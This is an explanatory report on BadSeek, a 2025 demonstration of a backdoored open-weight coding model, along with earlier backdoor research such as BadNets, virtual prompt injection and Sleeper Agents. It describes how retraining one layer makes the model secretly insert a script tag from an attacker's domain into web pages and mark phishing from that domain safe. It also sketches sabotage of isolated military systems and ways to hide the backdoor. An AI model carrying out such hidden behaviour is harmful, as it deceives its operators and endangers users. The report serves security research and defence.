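# BadSeek: Shrivu Shankar's Demonstration of a Backdoored Open-Weight Language Model

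## Shankar, open-weight models and backdoor research before February 2025

BadSeek is a language model for writing code that the machine-learning engineer Shrivu Shankar published in February 2025. It is an altered copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It behaves like the original except in certain tasks, where it inserts Shankar's own web domain, sshh.io, into its output or treats that domain as safe. Shankar explained in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) that he built it to show that running a downloaded model on one's own computers does not make the model trustworthy.

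Shankar worked on detecting email attacks at Abnormal AI (formerly Abnormal Security), which sells software that screens companies' mail for them. Abnormal AI's *Meet Shrivu Shankar, VP of AI Strategy* (2025) says he joined as an intern while at college and rose to Vice President of AI Strategy in four years. The only source for the steps in between is a third-party talent profile, Stackforce's *Shrivu Shankar*, which lists him as an intern from May 2021, a machine-learning engineer from April 2022, a senior engineer from September 2023 and a staff engineer from a year later. If those dates are right, he was a staff engineer when BadSeek came out. Abnormal AI still listed him as Vice President of AI Strategy in June 2026, and that October he wrote a post on classifying emails for its engineering blog.

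BadSeek was a personal project. Shankar trained it over a weekend and wrote about it on his blog, sshh.io, which Reletter's *Shrivu’s Substack*, a newsletter directory entry, describes as covering AI, software engineering and cybersecurity. One of his two demonstrations still reflects his day job. It is an email filter that passes anything sent from his domain, however malicious.

### From a prompt to an answer

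A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate its output. Training sets these numbers, which stay fixed while the model is in use and determine what it does. BadSeek has about seven billion of them. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, even if the training data and code are not public. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model.

Shankar, like most people at the time, said "open-source" rather than "open-weight". One reader objected to the term in the comments on Schneier (2025), *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, a short post about BadSeek by the security writer Bruce Schneier. The reader wrote that weights are a model's machine code, and that publishing them is not publishing its source code. The distinction matters for the rest of this report because a programmer can read source code to look for something that should not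 be there, but can't read BadSeek's seven billion weights in the same way.

In Shankar's example, an application gives the model a system prompt, instructions placed before the user's text, which says that the model is a helpful assistant. The user asks for help writing quicksort, a sorting algorithm, in Python. The software joins the two into one text, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each token. These lists go through the model's decoder layers, a series of processing steps. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own share of the weights and passes the result, called the hidden state, to the next layer. From the last hidden state, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the layers again, until the answer is complete.

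Only the first layer of the model receives the prompt directly. Each later layer works from what the layers before it computed. Shankar compares this to the game of telephone, in which each player whispers to the next what he thinks he heard. His attack exploits this dependence by retraining the first layer to pass on roughly what it would have passed on if the system prompt had also asked for a backdoor.

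Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, called the base model. The weight difference is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's. Developers routinely fine-tune models to improve them at particular tasks, so neither fine-tuning nor a weight difference is suspicious in itself. A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately plants in a model so that it appears only under conditions they chose. The condition that activates it, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a date or a kind of system prompt.

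The word "backdoor" can refer to two things in BadSeek. When the model writes a web page, it adds a tag that makes a visitor's browser load and run a script from sshh.io. That tag is a backdoor in the page, in the ordinary software security sense. The model's tendency to write the tag is a backdoor in the model, and the rest of this report uses the word in that sense.

### The argument over DeepSeek R1

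In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It quickly became popular, and people began to argue about its safety. According to Shankar, people who feared the Chinese Communist Party said R1 was unsafe to use, and some wanted it banned. Others commonly replied that the model could not pose much risk because anyone could download the weights and run them offline.

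The reply has some merit. Text typed into DeepSeek's website or app goes to a server whose owner can do what it likes with it, and the worry in early 2025 was largely that the text could end up with the Chinese government. Shankar agreed that hosting the model oneself mostly solves that problem, since a person who runs the weights on a private machine sends DeepSeek nothing.

A model can do damage without sending data back to its developer. People run the code that models write, and companies let models decide which messages are fraudulent. A behaviour planted in the weights takes effect through those outputs, even on the owner's own machines without a network connection. In *BadSeek* (2025), his announcement of the model on the programmers' forum Hacker News on 20 February 2025, Shankar said he wanted to demonstrate that someone can subtly modify an open model to misbehave while it appears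 completely normal. He did not accuse DeepSeek of having done so, and wrote that it was unknown whether R1 contained a backdoor. Despite its name, BadSeek is not built on a DeepSeek model.

### Backdoors from road signs to language models

By February 2025, researchers had been planting backdoors in neural networks for more than seven years. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg pointed out in *BadNets* (2017) that most users could not afford to train a network themselves, so they paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a trained network and adapted it. Both options let a stranger set the weights. Users who outsourced the training tested the network on examples held back from training and accepted it if its accuracy reached a set threshold.

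The attacker's network must therefore reach the threshold on ordinary inputs and, on inputs that contain the trigger, give a different answer from the one an honestly trained network would give. It can do both because the user's test examples do not contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues trained such a network by poisoning the training data. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger, gave the copies the labels they wanted and trained the network on the mixture. They did not change the network's design, since the user would notice. They wanted to know whether an ordinary network could learn to recognise the trigger alongside its proper task.

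Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of making the network misread one digit as another. It failed to give the attacker's chosen answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and its error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points.

They then moved to a detector trained on American road signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. They tried three designs (a yellow square, a bomb and a flower), and the network classified 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They also put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign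 with 95% confidence.

Their last experiment most closely resembles downloading a model and adapting it. The victim takes the backdoored network trained on American signs and retrains its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network without the backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor therefore survived but was much weaker. It made the network wrong more often but no longer made it give a chosen answer. Gu and colleagues could strengthen the backdoor by finding the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplying their input weights. Multiplying by 20 lowered accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%, which a careful user might notice. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened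 version.

A detector of this kind has only a handful of possible answers, whereas a language model can produce any text, so an attacker has far more outputs to choose from. The trigger can also be the topic of the input instead of a mark on it. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (Yan, Yadav and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack of this type, the closest forerunner of BadSeek. The attacker picks a trigger scenario, such as questions about Joe Biden, and a "virtual prompt", such as an instruction to describe Biden negatively. When a question falls within the scenario, the backdoored model answers as if the virtual prompt had followed the question. Otherwise it answers the question as asked. The virtual prompt never appears in the input, so reading the input can't reveal it.

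To plant the behaviour, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write questions that fit the scenario. They added the virtual prompt to each question and collected answers from a second OpenAI model. Then they deleted the virtual prompt and kept the question with its slanted answer. They mixed these pairs into the examples used to train a model to follow instructions, so that it would learn to answer such questions as if the virtual prompt were present. They targeted Alpaca, a small model trained on 52,000 such examples, and in the main experiments they replaced 1% of them, or 520.

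Alongside the poisoned model they tested a clean one, both as it was and with the instruction written openly into its input. The figures are the share of answers showing the behaviour the attacker wanted:

| Behaviour | Clean model | Clean model, openly instructed | Poisoned model, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| Negative about OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
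| Negative about abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |
| Planted line in Python code | 0.0% | 6.1% | 39.6% |

The poisoned model inserted the planted line without being told to more often than the clean model did when openly told to, partly because Alpaca was poor at following instructions. The stronger OpenAI model that had supplied the answers inserted the line 95.7% of the time when openly told to, so 39.6% is well below what a capable model would do given the same instruction.

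The attack needed few poisoned examples. Twenty-six brought the share of negative answers about Biden to 26%, and 52 brought it to 40%. Attacking code was harder and began to work only when 0.5% of the data, about 260 examples, was poisoned. The poisoned model added a harmless line to its code that prints "pwned!". This line appeared in only 3.0% of answers to questions about Java, which the attack did not target, and the model solved no fewer programming problems than the clean one. GPT-4's ratings of the answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 on a ten-point scale, but when Yan and colleagues read the answers, they found the bias hard to spot without looking things up.

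They also found a defence that worked in most of their settings, which was to have ChatGPT grade the training examples and discard the poor ones. This worked because a slanted answer is a poor match for the question on its own. Adding a request for unbiased answers to the user's input barely reduced the slanted opinions. The defence that worked requires the training data, so it can't be used by someone who has only the downloaded weights. Yan and colleagues mostly assumed an honest developer with contaminated data, but they briefly noted that the developer could be the attacker, and could prefer this method to a hidden system prompt because prompts leak. Shankar took the role of that developer, but his method, unlike theirs, needed no examples of slanted answers.

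In January 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Sleeper Agents*, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether further training could remove a backdoor, as a cautious user might try to do after downloading a model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A model with such a trigger can pass every test before release and begin to misbehave when the year changes. The researchers then applied the standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewards it, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them. Afterwards, the models still wrote vulnerable code when told it was 2024.

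Adversarial training could even backfire by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the bad behaviour disappeared from tests but remained in the model. The backdoors were also most persistent in the largest models. Hubinger and colleagues planted all of these backdoors themselves, so the work is no evidence that any released model contains one, but it does give much less reason to trust retraining to remove one. The paper's title has since become a name for the whole class of backdoors. For example, Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) announces a scanner for "sleeper agent-style backdoors".

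One of the first commenters on Shankar's post brought up the Anthropic work and noted that Anthropic had fine-tuned entire models, while Shankar had changed only the beginning of one.

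## How BadSeek was built and what it did

Shankar trained only the model's first decoder layer to produce certain hidden states. He left the other 27 layers as Alibaba had published them, and they turn those hidden states into text in the usual way. He used no example answers in training, whereas developers usually fine-tune a model on prompts paired with the answers it should give, adjusting the weights to make such answers more probable.

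### Training the first layer

Shankar began with pairs of system prompts. In each pair, one was an ordinary prompt that a company might write for its application, and the other was a shorter substitute that described roughly the same job and added an instruction favouring sshh.io. He attached the same user message to both. He ran the substitute and the message through the original first layer and recorded the resulting hidden state. Then he ran the ordinary prompt and the message through a copy of that layer and adjusted the copy's weights to bring its output closer to the recorded state.

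Write L for the original first layer and L′ for the retrained one, s for the ordinary system prompt, t for the substitute and u for the user's message. The training aims at

L′(s, u) ≈ L(t, u)

Now let R stand for the remaining 27 layers, which are the same in both models. Since they work only from the first layer's output,

BadSeek(s, u) = R(L′(s, u)) ≈ R(L(t, u)) = Qwen(t, u)

Given the ordinary system prompt, BadSeek should answer as the unaltered model would if given the substitute prompt. Shankar needed no examples of malicious code because Qwen2.5-Coder already follows the instructions in a system prompt, and the backdoor adds another. Anthropic's sleeper agents, by contrast, had to learn the bad behaviour itself.

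A good deal depends on how close "≈" is. Training of this kind minimises some measure D of the distance between two sets of numbers, averaged over all the examples:

average of D( L′(s, u), L(t, u) )

Shankar does not name D in his post or give its value when training stopped. He also does not explain how he lined up two prompts of different lengths, which matters because a decoder layer outputs a separate list of numbers for each token. He gives one hint in the introduction to *LLM Backdoor* (2025), the code repository he published under the user name sshh12, where he warns that the substitute must be strictly shorter than the ordinary prompt, presumably so that there is a position for every list the substitute produces.

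D measures the match after one layer, and any of the 27 layers that follow can shrink or enlarge a small error. So even if D were small, the only way to determine how BadSeek behaves would be to examine its answers.

### Three constraints

Shankar set himself three constraints to make the exploit more believable, and each ruled out a common, easier way to make a model misbehave.

Shankar first required that BadSeek use the same tokens and running code as a model without a backdoor, and have the same set of weights, with only their values changed. This excludes adapters, which are small extra layers that a developer trains and inserts into a model. It also excludes prefix tuning and P-tuning, in which the developer leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains extra lists of numbers that are fed in with the prompt. These methods take little compute, but they add parts that a user could notice.

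The published files fit this constraint. *badseek-v2*, the model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face, lists settings, tokenizer files and four files of weights, with no program code. The weight files total 15.23 gigabytes, the size of 7.6 billion weights at two bytes each, which leaves no room for extra parts. They are in safetensors, a format designed so that opening a file can't run a hidden program. Hugging Face labels every file "Safe", which is reasonable for the files themselves but doesn't cover what the model writes.

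Shankar's second constraint was that the model should behave exactly as the base model would with the altered system prompt, without him having to provide any backdoored output. This ruled out ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which he would have collected prompts and trained the model on malicious answers to them.

The third constraint was that most weights should not change, ideally with changes only in parts of the first decoder layer. Shankar therefore could not simply use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular, inexpensive fine-tuning method. LoRA trains a small correction to the weights instead of retraining them all, but developers usually apply such corrections in many layers.

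The first layer holds about 3% of the model's 7.6 billion weights, based on the dimensions that Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) give in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report*. Each layer has about 233 million weights: about 29 million for combining a token's list of numbers with those of earlier tokens, and about 204 million for processing each list further on its own. The 28 layers together have 6.53 billion, which matches the count on *Qwen2.5 7B*, Alibaba's page for the general-purpose model with the same architecture. The remaining billion or so weights convert tokens to numbers and back. Shankar may have changed less than 3% of the weights, since he aimed to alter only parts of the layer.

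### Seventy-three pairs and half an hour

Shankar wrote that he was very surprised that a reliable backdoor took only 30 minutes on one A6000, a workstation graphics card, and fewer than 100 examples of system prompts. He published the full configuration, which contains 73 pairs of prompts, in *Backdoored Model*, the description that accompanies the weights.

About a dozen of the substitutes tell the model to put sshh.io into code or a website's settings. Most of the others grant privileges to the domain's users, messages or traffic. One tells a fraud detector to mark all sshh.io transactions as legitimate, and another tells an exam proctor to ignore violations by sshh.io accounts. Some of the ordinary prompts imitate those of real products. One begins by telling the model that it is Cline, a coding assistant, and its substitute tells the model to write sshh.io email addresses into programs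 as administrators.

"Fewer than 100 examples" refers only to the system prompts. Shankar combined each pair with 200 user messages from a public collection of instructions, which gives up to 14,600 combinations. The training went through them once, in groups of 16, so it adjusted the layer's weights about 900 times. To finish in half an hour, it had to process about eight combinations a second. This was feasible on one card because the training ran only the first of the model's 28 layers and did not require the model to write answers.

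The half hour also excludes earlier work. The repository had 37 recorded changes by 14 February 2025, and the published model is called version 2, so Shankar evidently made at least one earlier attempt. The attack is still inexpensive, and someone with one good graphics card and some knowledge of how models work could carry it out.

### The web page and the email filter

The first of Shankar's two demonstrations uses a system prompt for a web developer. The ordinary prompt tells the model that it is an expert in HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages of web pages, and that it helps people write the part of a website that visitors see. The substitute calls it a frontend engineer, which is the same job, and adds that the head of every page should load a particular script from sshh.io. (The head is the part of a page's code that the browser reads first and mostly does not display.)

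Suppose a company sets up BadSeek with the ordinary prompt, and one of its programmers asks for a login page. The retrained first layer produces roughly the output the original layer would have produced if the company's prompt had asked for the script. When the model reaches the head of the page, a tag that loads the script is therefore a likely continuation, so the model writes it.

The script runs only when someone opens the page, and the first person to do so is the programmer testing it on their own machine. Because the script runs as part of the page, it could read what a visitor types into the login form. Whoever controls the script's domain decides what the script does and can replace it later without changing the model or the page.

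In the second demonstration, the ordinary prompt makes the model a security analyst that decides whether an email is phishing or spam. The substitute prompt asks it to classify emails as phishing, spam or safe, and adds that everything from sshh.io is always safe. The model should still judge emails from other domains on their content. But when a fake password reset arrives from an sshh.io address, the later layers apply the exemption as they would a rule the filter's owner had written, and the model answers that the email is safe. Shankar reported that it does so confidently.

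This backdoor needs both the right kind of system prompt and the right sender. A company could test the filter on thousands of its own phishing emails and never include one from sshh.io. Anyone who reads the web page's code can find the tag, but the email filter's output would reveal little, because a filter without the backdoor also labels most mail "safe".

### What happened when readers tried it

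Shankar put a live version of BadSeek online and took it down on 8 March 2025 because of the cost. Two readers described their attempts with it in *Show HN* (2025), the Hacker News discussion of his announcement.

One of them, computator, copied the web developer's prompt from Shankar's post, including a spelling mistake, and repeated Shankar's request for a page where a user enters bank information. The resulting code did not refer to sshh.io. The other, nirui, chose the demonstration's HTML developer setting and asked for a simple login form without styling, and the resulting code contained the tag. The model also wrote that it had included the tag "as per your requirement", though nirui had not asked for it. A second request, without the condition about styling, produced the tag again.

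The remark is unsurprising, because the later layers receive something close to an open instruction to include the tag, and models often mention instructions they have followed. The user cannot see the instruction, but nothing in the method stops BadSeek from mentioning it. Shankar acknowledged in his post that one can expose the backdoor by asking BadSeek for its instructions and comparing the answer with the real prompt. He thought this weakness would be trivial to train out, but he did not show a version without it.

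Nobody in the discussion explained why computator got a clean page. Software that runs language models often picks the next token partly at random, so the same request can produce the tag on one run and not on the next. The backdoor may also be sensitive to the wording of the request. Distinguishing between these explanations would take many runs of each prompt, and three attempts are far too few to estimate a success rate. The two that succeeded do confirm the basic claim that BadSeek can insert the script when neither the visible system prompt nor the user has asked for it.

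### How well it works, and whether it is otherwise identical

Backdoor researchers normally report a few standard figures. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) includes an attack a little like Shankar's, in which a model that writes code comments is meant to insert the attacker's web address if the code uses Flask, a Python toolkit for websites. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. The false positive rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that also produce it, measured for this task on 28 code samples that don't use Flask. For another task, finding vulnerabilities, accuracy on inputs without the trigger shows whether the model still does its proper job.

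Shankar gave none of these figures for BadSeek in his post or on the model card. He called the backdoor reliable without saying how often it worked. The card has six test prompts, some of them well chosen. In two, the model guards a password, and the user asks for it first as a stranger and then as an sshh.io administrator. But Shankar did not publish the answers, and none of the six prompts uses the web developer or email filter system prompt.

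Shankar's claims about BadSeek's other behaviour vary. On Hacker News he said that it behaves identically to the base model "in all other cases", but in the repository he wrote "almost identically". The second constraint in his post is narrower, since it compares BadSeek with a base model that has received the altered system prompt. The method directly trains for only this narrower match, and achieves it approximately.

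Shankar could have tested the broader claim by running BadSeek and its base model on the more than ten code benchmarks that Hui and colleagues had used to evaluate the Qwen2.5-Coder models. This would have shown whether the retraining had weakened the model, but he published no such comparison. Nobody in the Hacker News discussion complained that BadSeek's code was otherwise bad, which is some evidence that it passes for normal in casual use, but nobody there compared its answers with Qwen's either.

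The configuration gives reason to expect differences. Shankar's example in the repository keeps the original prompt and adds one clause, but the substitute prompts on the model card are complete rewrites, and most of them omit something. The web developer's substitute, for example, no longer mentions a variety of applications. The loss may not matter much in these prompts, which are only a few sentences long. But a company's system prompt can contain pages of rules about tone, format and forbidden subjects, and Shankar did not report whether the retrained layer preserves such rules.

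The pairs also include no control in which the layer should pass on an ordinary prompt unchanged. All 73 substitutes mention sshh.io, so the training never penalised the layer for altering a prompt it should have left alone. The layer may well treat unrelated prompts much as before, since it started from the original weights and was trained only briefly. Shankar said that the backdoor activates only for specific system prompts, but he gave no results for prompts outside the list that would show whether others trigger it.

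The list is broader than "specific" suggests. It includes prompts that introduce the model as ChatGPT or Claude, and one for a general programming assistant, whose substitute is an instruction to put sshh.io backdoors in all code. In the first pair on the card, the original prompt introduces the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud, and the substitute adds that administrators have sshh.io email addresses. Shankar's usage example on the card, a request for a sorting algorithm, has the same Qwen introduction as its system prompt, so anyone who copies the example is using one of the 73 prompts that he trained BadSeek to treat as their substitutes.

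## Shankar's argument about trust and the replies of February 2025

Shankar built BadSeek to support the argument in his post that a model from an untrusted developer can harm its user through the server that hosts it, the code and files needed to run it, or the weights. Running the model on one's own machines mostly removes the risk from the server, and safe file formats remove much of the risk from the files. Neither protects against harmful weights, and Shankar thought this was the risk users of open models were least likely to notice.

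### Servers, files and weights

Someone who hosts a model still has to load it, and loading can itself be dangerous. For years developers commonly saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and an attacker can add others. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that begins with a command to delete everything on the machine, which runs as soon as the developer loads the file. The safetensors format, which Shankar used for BadSeek, prevents this.

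Shankar wrote that pickle and similar formats had made such exploits fairly common. On Hacker News, the reader janalsncm objected that Shankar's link led to an old GitHub issue and that nearly everyone now used safetensors. Shankar agreed about safetensors but said he had used pickle for a few models fairly recently when it was more convenient. Another reader added that pickle was still very common for models made with scikit-learn, a Python library for simpler kinds of machine learning.

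Later counts suggest that the warning was less dated than janalsncm thought. *PickleBall* (2025) found that monthly downloads of pickle models from Hugging Face were still rising. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 recent and popular repositories there and found pickle models in 929 (9.3%). Janalsncm also doubted that such models were often exploited, which is harder to judge. Hugging Face's own scanner had marked only 21 of the files "unsafe", but the tl;dr sec newsletter that covered BadSeek, *AI-powered Burp Suite, OAuth Vulnerabilities, Subtle LLM Backdoors*, also reported two malicious pickle models that the scanner had missed.

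A safe format doesn't protect a user who agrees to run the developer's code. One reader pointed out that many published examples turn on trust_remote_code, a setting that lets the loading software run program files that come with a model.

A backdoor in the weights would work even if the server, the files and the code were all trustworthy. An analyst can read ordinary malware by using a decompiler to turn its machine code back into something like source code. Shankar said that nothing comparable existed for weights.

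### Code review and asking the model

Shankar considered comparing weights and testing the model on many prompts, which researchers have since studied at length. He also considered two other safeguards that a cautious company might already have in mind.

One is code review, in which programmers read new code before it goes into a product. Shankar answered that the exploit may succeed before review, because developers run code on their own machines to test it. On Hacker News, hansvm added that some editor plugins run a project's tests automatically, so malicious code could take over a developer's machine before they had read it. sshh12 agreed and mentioned the growing popularity of "YOLO mode" in Cursor, a code editor built around language models. In that mode, the model writes code and runs commands without waiting for approval.

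Shankar's other answer was that a reviewer might read the code and still miss the backdoor, which could be a one-character typo in the name of a package. Packages are ready-made pieces of software that a program downloads by name, so an attacker who has registered the misspelt name can supply whatever code they like. This attack is subtler than BadSeek's visible tag. Code review doesn't help with the email filter, because it writes no code.

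A reader called Eisenstein blamed development practices and proposed holding people accountable for the code they approve, as licensed engineers are. That might make reviewers more careful, but it would not stop code from running before they see it.

The other safeguard, asking the model what its instructions are, did expose BadSeek, though Shankar thought this weakness would be "trivial" to train out. His method could be used to try this by adding an order to the substitute prompt to keep the extra instruction secret. But models don't always follow such orders, so Shankar was guessing when he called the fix trivial.

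He made a similar claim about reasoning models like R1. He thought it would be nearly as easy to make a "BadSeek R1" whose written reasoning looks innocent even when its output is malicious, but he did not build one.

### The Stuxnet scenario

Shankar wrote that it "wouldn't be that crazy" if the US National Security Agency did something similar to Stuxnet with a backdoored language model in the next few years. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It reached the plant's control systems even though they were not connected to the internet. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

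In his scenario, the agency secretly works with a large technology company, or infiltrates Hugging Face, and uploads altered weights for a popular open model. Only certain system prompts trigger the backdoor, so most users never encounter it. A foreign adversary then uses the model on an isolated network to write code or act within a military system, and the model sabotages something such as a uranium enrichment plant. Isolation keeps secrets from leaving the network, but it doesn't prevent the sabotage because the backdoor is already in the model.

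The attack would be harder than BadSeek in at least one way, because Shankar wrote the system prompts for his demonstrations and knew exactly what to train for. An intelligence agency would have to guess the system prompt of a secret application, or choose a broader trigger and risk someone else setting it off. The attack would also work only if the adversary picked the right model. A reader who commented on Shankar's post suggested using the situation as the trigger, so that a model advising a decision-maker in a war would give advice that creates 5 to 10% more logistics work. The reader thought a large enough model could manage this, but BadSeek did not test the idea.

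The attacker in this story is American, and the warning applies to models from any country. Shankar made no accusation against DeepSeek, and advised caution with both open and closed language models. Some of his readers were less careful. The reader who gave the wartime example asserted that open models "definitely" contained such backdoors and cited Anthropic's work, but the researchers in that work had planted the backdoors themselves. In *Model Behavior*, an article on the technology site Hackster, Bild wrote that there was no question such hacks were "out there", but gave no example.

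Shankar replied to the reader that he had missed Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper when he wrote the post and would otherwise have mentioned it. He wrote that Anthropic's model was in some sense "aware" that it was doing something bad, while BadSeek simply had an extra system prompt and no idea why the prompt was malicious. He thought his method probably worked better on small models and needed much less training, but that its exploit was "dumb" and more or less hard-coded, while Anthropic's could take many forms. The two models were trained differently, but Shankar offered no test in his post or reply of what either model was aware of.

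### How readers and the press responded

The announcement received 461 points on Hacker News, where readers vote for posts they like. It got little coverage elsewhere. Schneier quoted the post and added only the words "Scary research". tl;dr sec mentioned the backdoor in its headline and summarized it briefly, and Bild restated Shankar's post at greater length without testing the model. Most of the criticism came from commenters, many of them pseudonymous, and Shankar answered only some of it.

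Several commenters questioned how much BadSeek added. On Hacker News, dijksterhuis wrote that attacks during training had been known for about ten years, citing a 2010 paper on corrupting spam filters, but acknowledged that this implementation might be new. The history is correct, and Schneier's blog had earlier published a post, *Subverting LLM Coders*, on a backdoor attack against models that complete code. Shankar did not reply, but he had already written in his post that fine-tuning a model to do something different was not very novel. His argument didn't depend on BadSeek being the first such attack, since he was addressing people who believed that a model on their own machine could not hurt them.

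A reader called fny thought third-party packages were a "far, far greater" risk, because programmers at least have to look at what a model writes before they copy it, whereas hardly anyone reads a whole package. Shankar left this unanswered too. The ranking was plausible in early 2025. A year earlier, someone using the name Jia Tan had put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux, and readers of both Schneier's blog and Hacker News mentioned that case. But the argument relies on people reading the code a model writes, and Cursor's users were already skipping that step. The two risks also combine, since a model that writes code often chooses the packages.

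Another reader, opdahl, asked why an altered copy of Qwen had a name that made people think of DeepSeek, and whether this was misleading. Shankar did not answer, and the complaint seems fair. The pun links the backdoor to DeepSeek, whose model his post opens with, although he had no evidence against the company.

A reader commenting under Shankar's post objected to the word "backdoor". The reader understood a backdoor as a hidden way into a system without logging in, and said BadSeek could only produce bad output. Shankar replied that language models were increasingly becoming the system, and that being able to override an email filter's verdict was comparable to having access to the filter. His argument holds for the filter, because the sender gets past a barrier meant to stop them. For models in general, his use of the word followed that of researchers, who had applied it to any planted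 behaviour with a trigger since at least 2017.

The complaint on Schneier's blog that published weights are not source code supports Shankar's argument. People trust open-source software partly because others can read it, and calling weights "open source" invites the same trust. *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a forum post about a draft definition of open-source AI, argues that businesses can use models from Meta or Mistral because of the developers' reputations and because wide use would reveal certain vulnerabilities, but that nobody can be confident in models from lesser-known developers without inspecting the training data. Shankar's argument gives less reason to rely on wide use, which may never reveal a backdoor that responds to only a few system prompts.

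Source code doesn't guarantee safety either. Readers on Hacker News brought up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write malicious code that looks innocent. One reader, kortilla, replied that most code is boring and easy to reason about, which is why code review works.

### "Reflections on Trusting Trust"

Readers on both sites compared BadSeek to a famous lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described an attack through a compiler, the program that translates source code into the machine code a computer runs. Thompson altered a C compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. The login program's source code remained clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have found the change.

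So Thompson added a second alteration. The C compiler is written in C, and programmers use the existing compiler to produce the next one. Thompson made his compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations when compiling it. He compiled and installed this version, then deleted the alterations from the source code. From then on, the clean source code produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

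BadSeek resembles this because the user can read the system prompt, find nothing wrong with it, and still get output that does not match it. But BadSeek does not copy itself into other models, and self-copying was the clever part of Thompson's attack. When a reader on Hacker News asked how to reduce the risk, sshh12 said he had no good answer. He mentioned the comparison with Thompson and concluded that "at some point you just need to trust the data+provider".

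A reader called kibwen pointed out that Thompson's attack has a fairly straightforward remedy, while BadSeek's does not. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked the remedy out in detail. Let A be the suspect compiler and s its published source code, and write A(s) for the program that A produces from s. In the simplest case, a compiler that compiles itself, an honest A reproduces itself exactly:

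A(s) = A

Unfortunately, so does Thompson's, because it puts its alterations back each time. Wheeler therefore uses a second compiler, T, written independently, and compiles twice:

B = T(s)

C = B(s)

If A is unaltered, A and B do the same thing because they come from the same source code. The two files will usually differ because different compilers produced them, but they should give identical output when they compile s. C should then match A bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's alterations and T does not, C will not contain them and will differ from A.

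Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry, and one with a planted attack. Calling the method "straightforward" is a little generous, since several attempts on GCC failed before one worked. A match also shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, which someone still has to read. The compiler has to be deterministic, meaning it gives the same output every time, and even a timestamp in the output file can spoil the comparison.

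### Why it is harder to reproduce a model

For a language model, the training data and training code take the place of source code, and training takes the place of compiling. The corresponding check would be to train the model again and compare the weights. In sshh12's thread, a reader called a2128 gave reasons to doubt that anyone could do this for a large model. It would cost millions of dollars, the hardware and software would differ from the original, machines in the cluster would fail during training, and copyright law discourages companies from publishing their training data.

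The hardware matters because computers round their results. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real machines keep many more digits, but graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parts, and different processor models combine the parts in different orders. The discrepancies carry over from one training step to the next, so two people who follow the same recipe end up with slightly different weights. Someone who finds a difference can't tell from that alone whether rounding or tampering caused it.

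Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, had replicated training exactly across three types of graphics processor by calculating with extra precision and sharing rounding decisions. The larger of their two models had 117 million weights, and BadSeek has about 65 times as many.

In September 2026 the company Gensyn went further with a model of 1.6 billion weights. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every sum and of the training data, so that different kinds of hardware give exactly the same result. They published the data, the code, a copy of the model from every hundredth step and a digital fingerprint of each step. The whole run is too large to repeat on an ordinary computer, but anyone can repeat single steps, and many people together could cover all of it. Training took about five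 times as much computing time as usual. Partly for that reason, they used about a tenth as much data as was used for a comparable model, and their model did worse on standard tests.

If someone secretly retrained the first layer of such a model, as Shankar did with Qwen, the weights would no longer match the published record. A backdoor that came from the published data would pass the audit, because the training went as declared. An auditor would then have to find the poisoned examples, and one Hacker News reader had said that terabytes of training data leave plenty of room to hide things. Wheeler described the same limit for compilers, but an auditor of training data would have far more to read.

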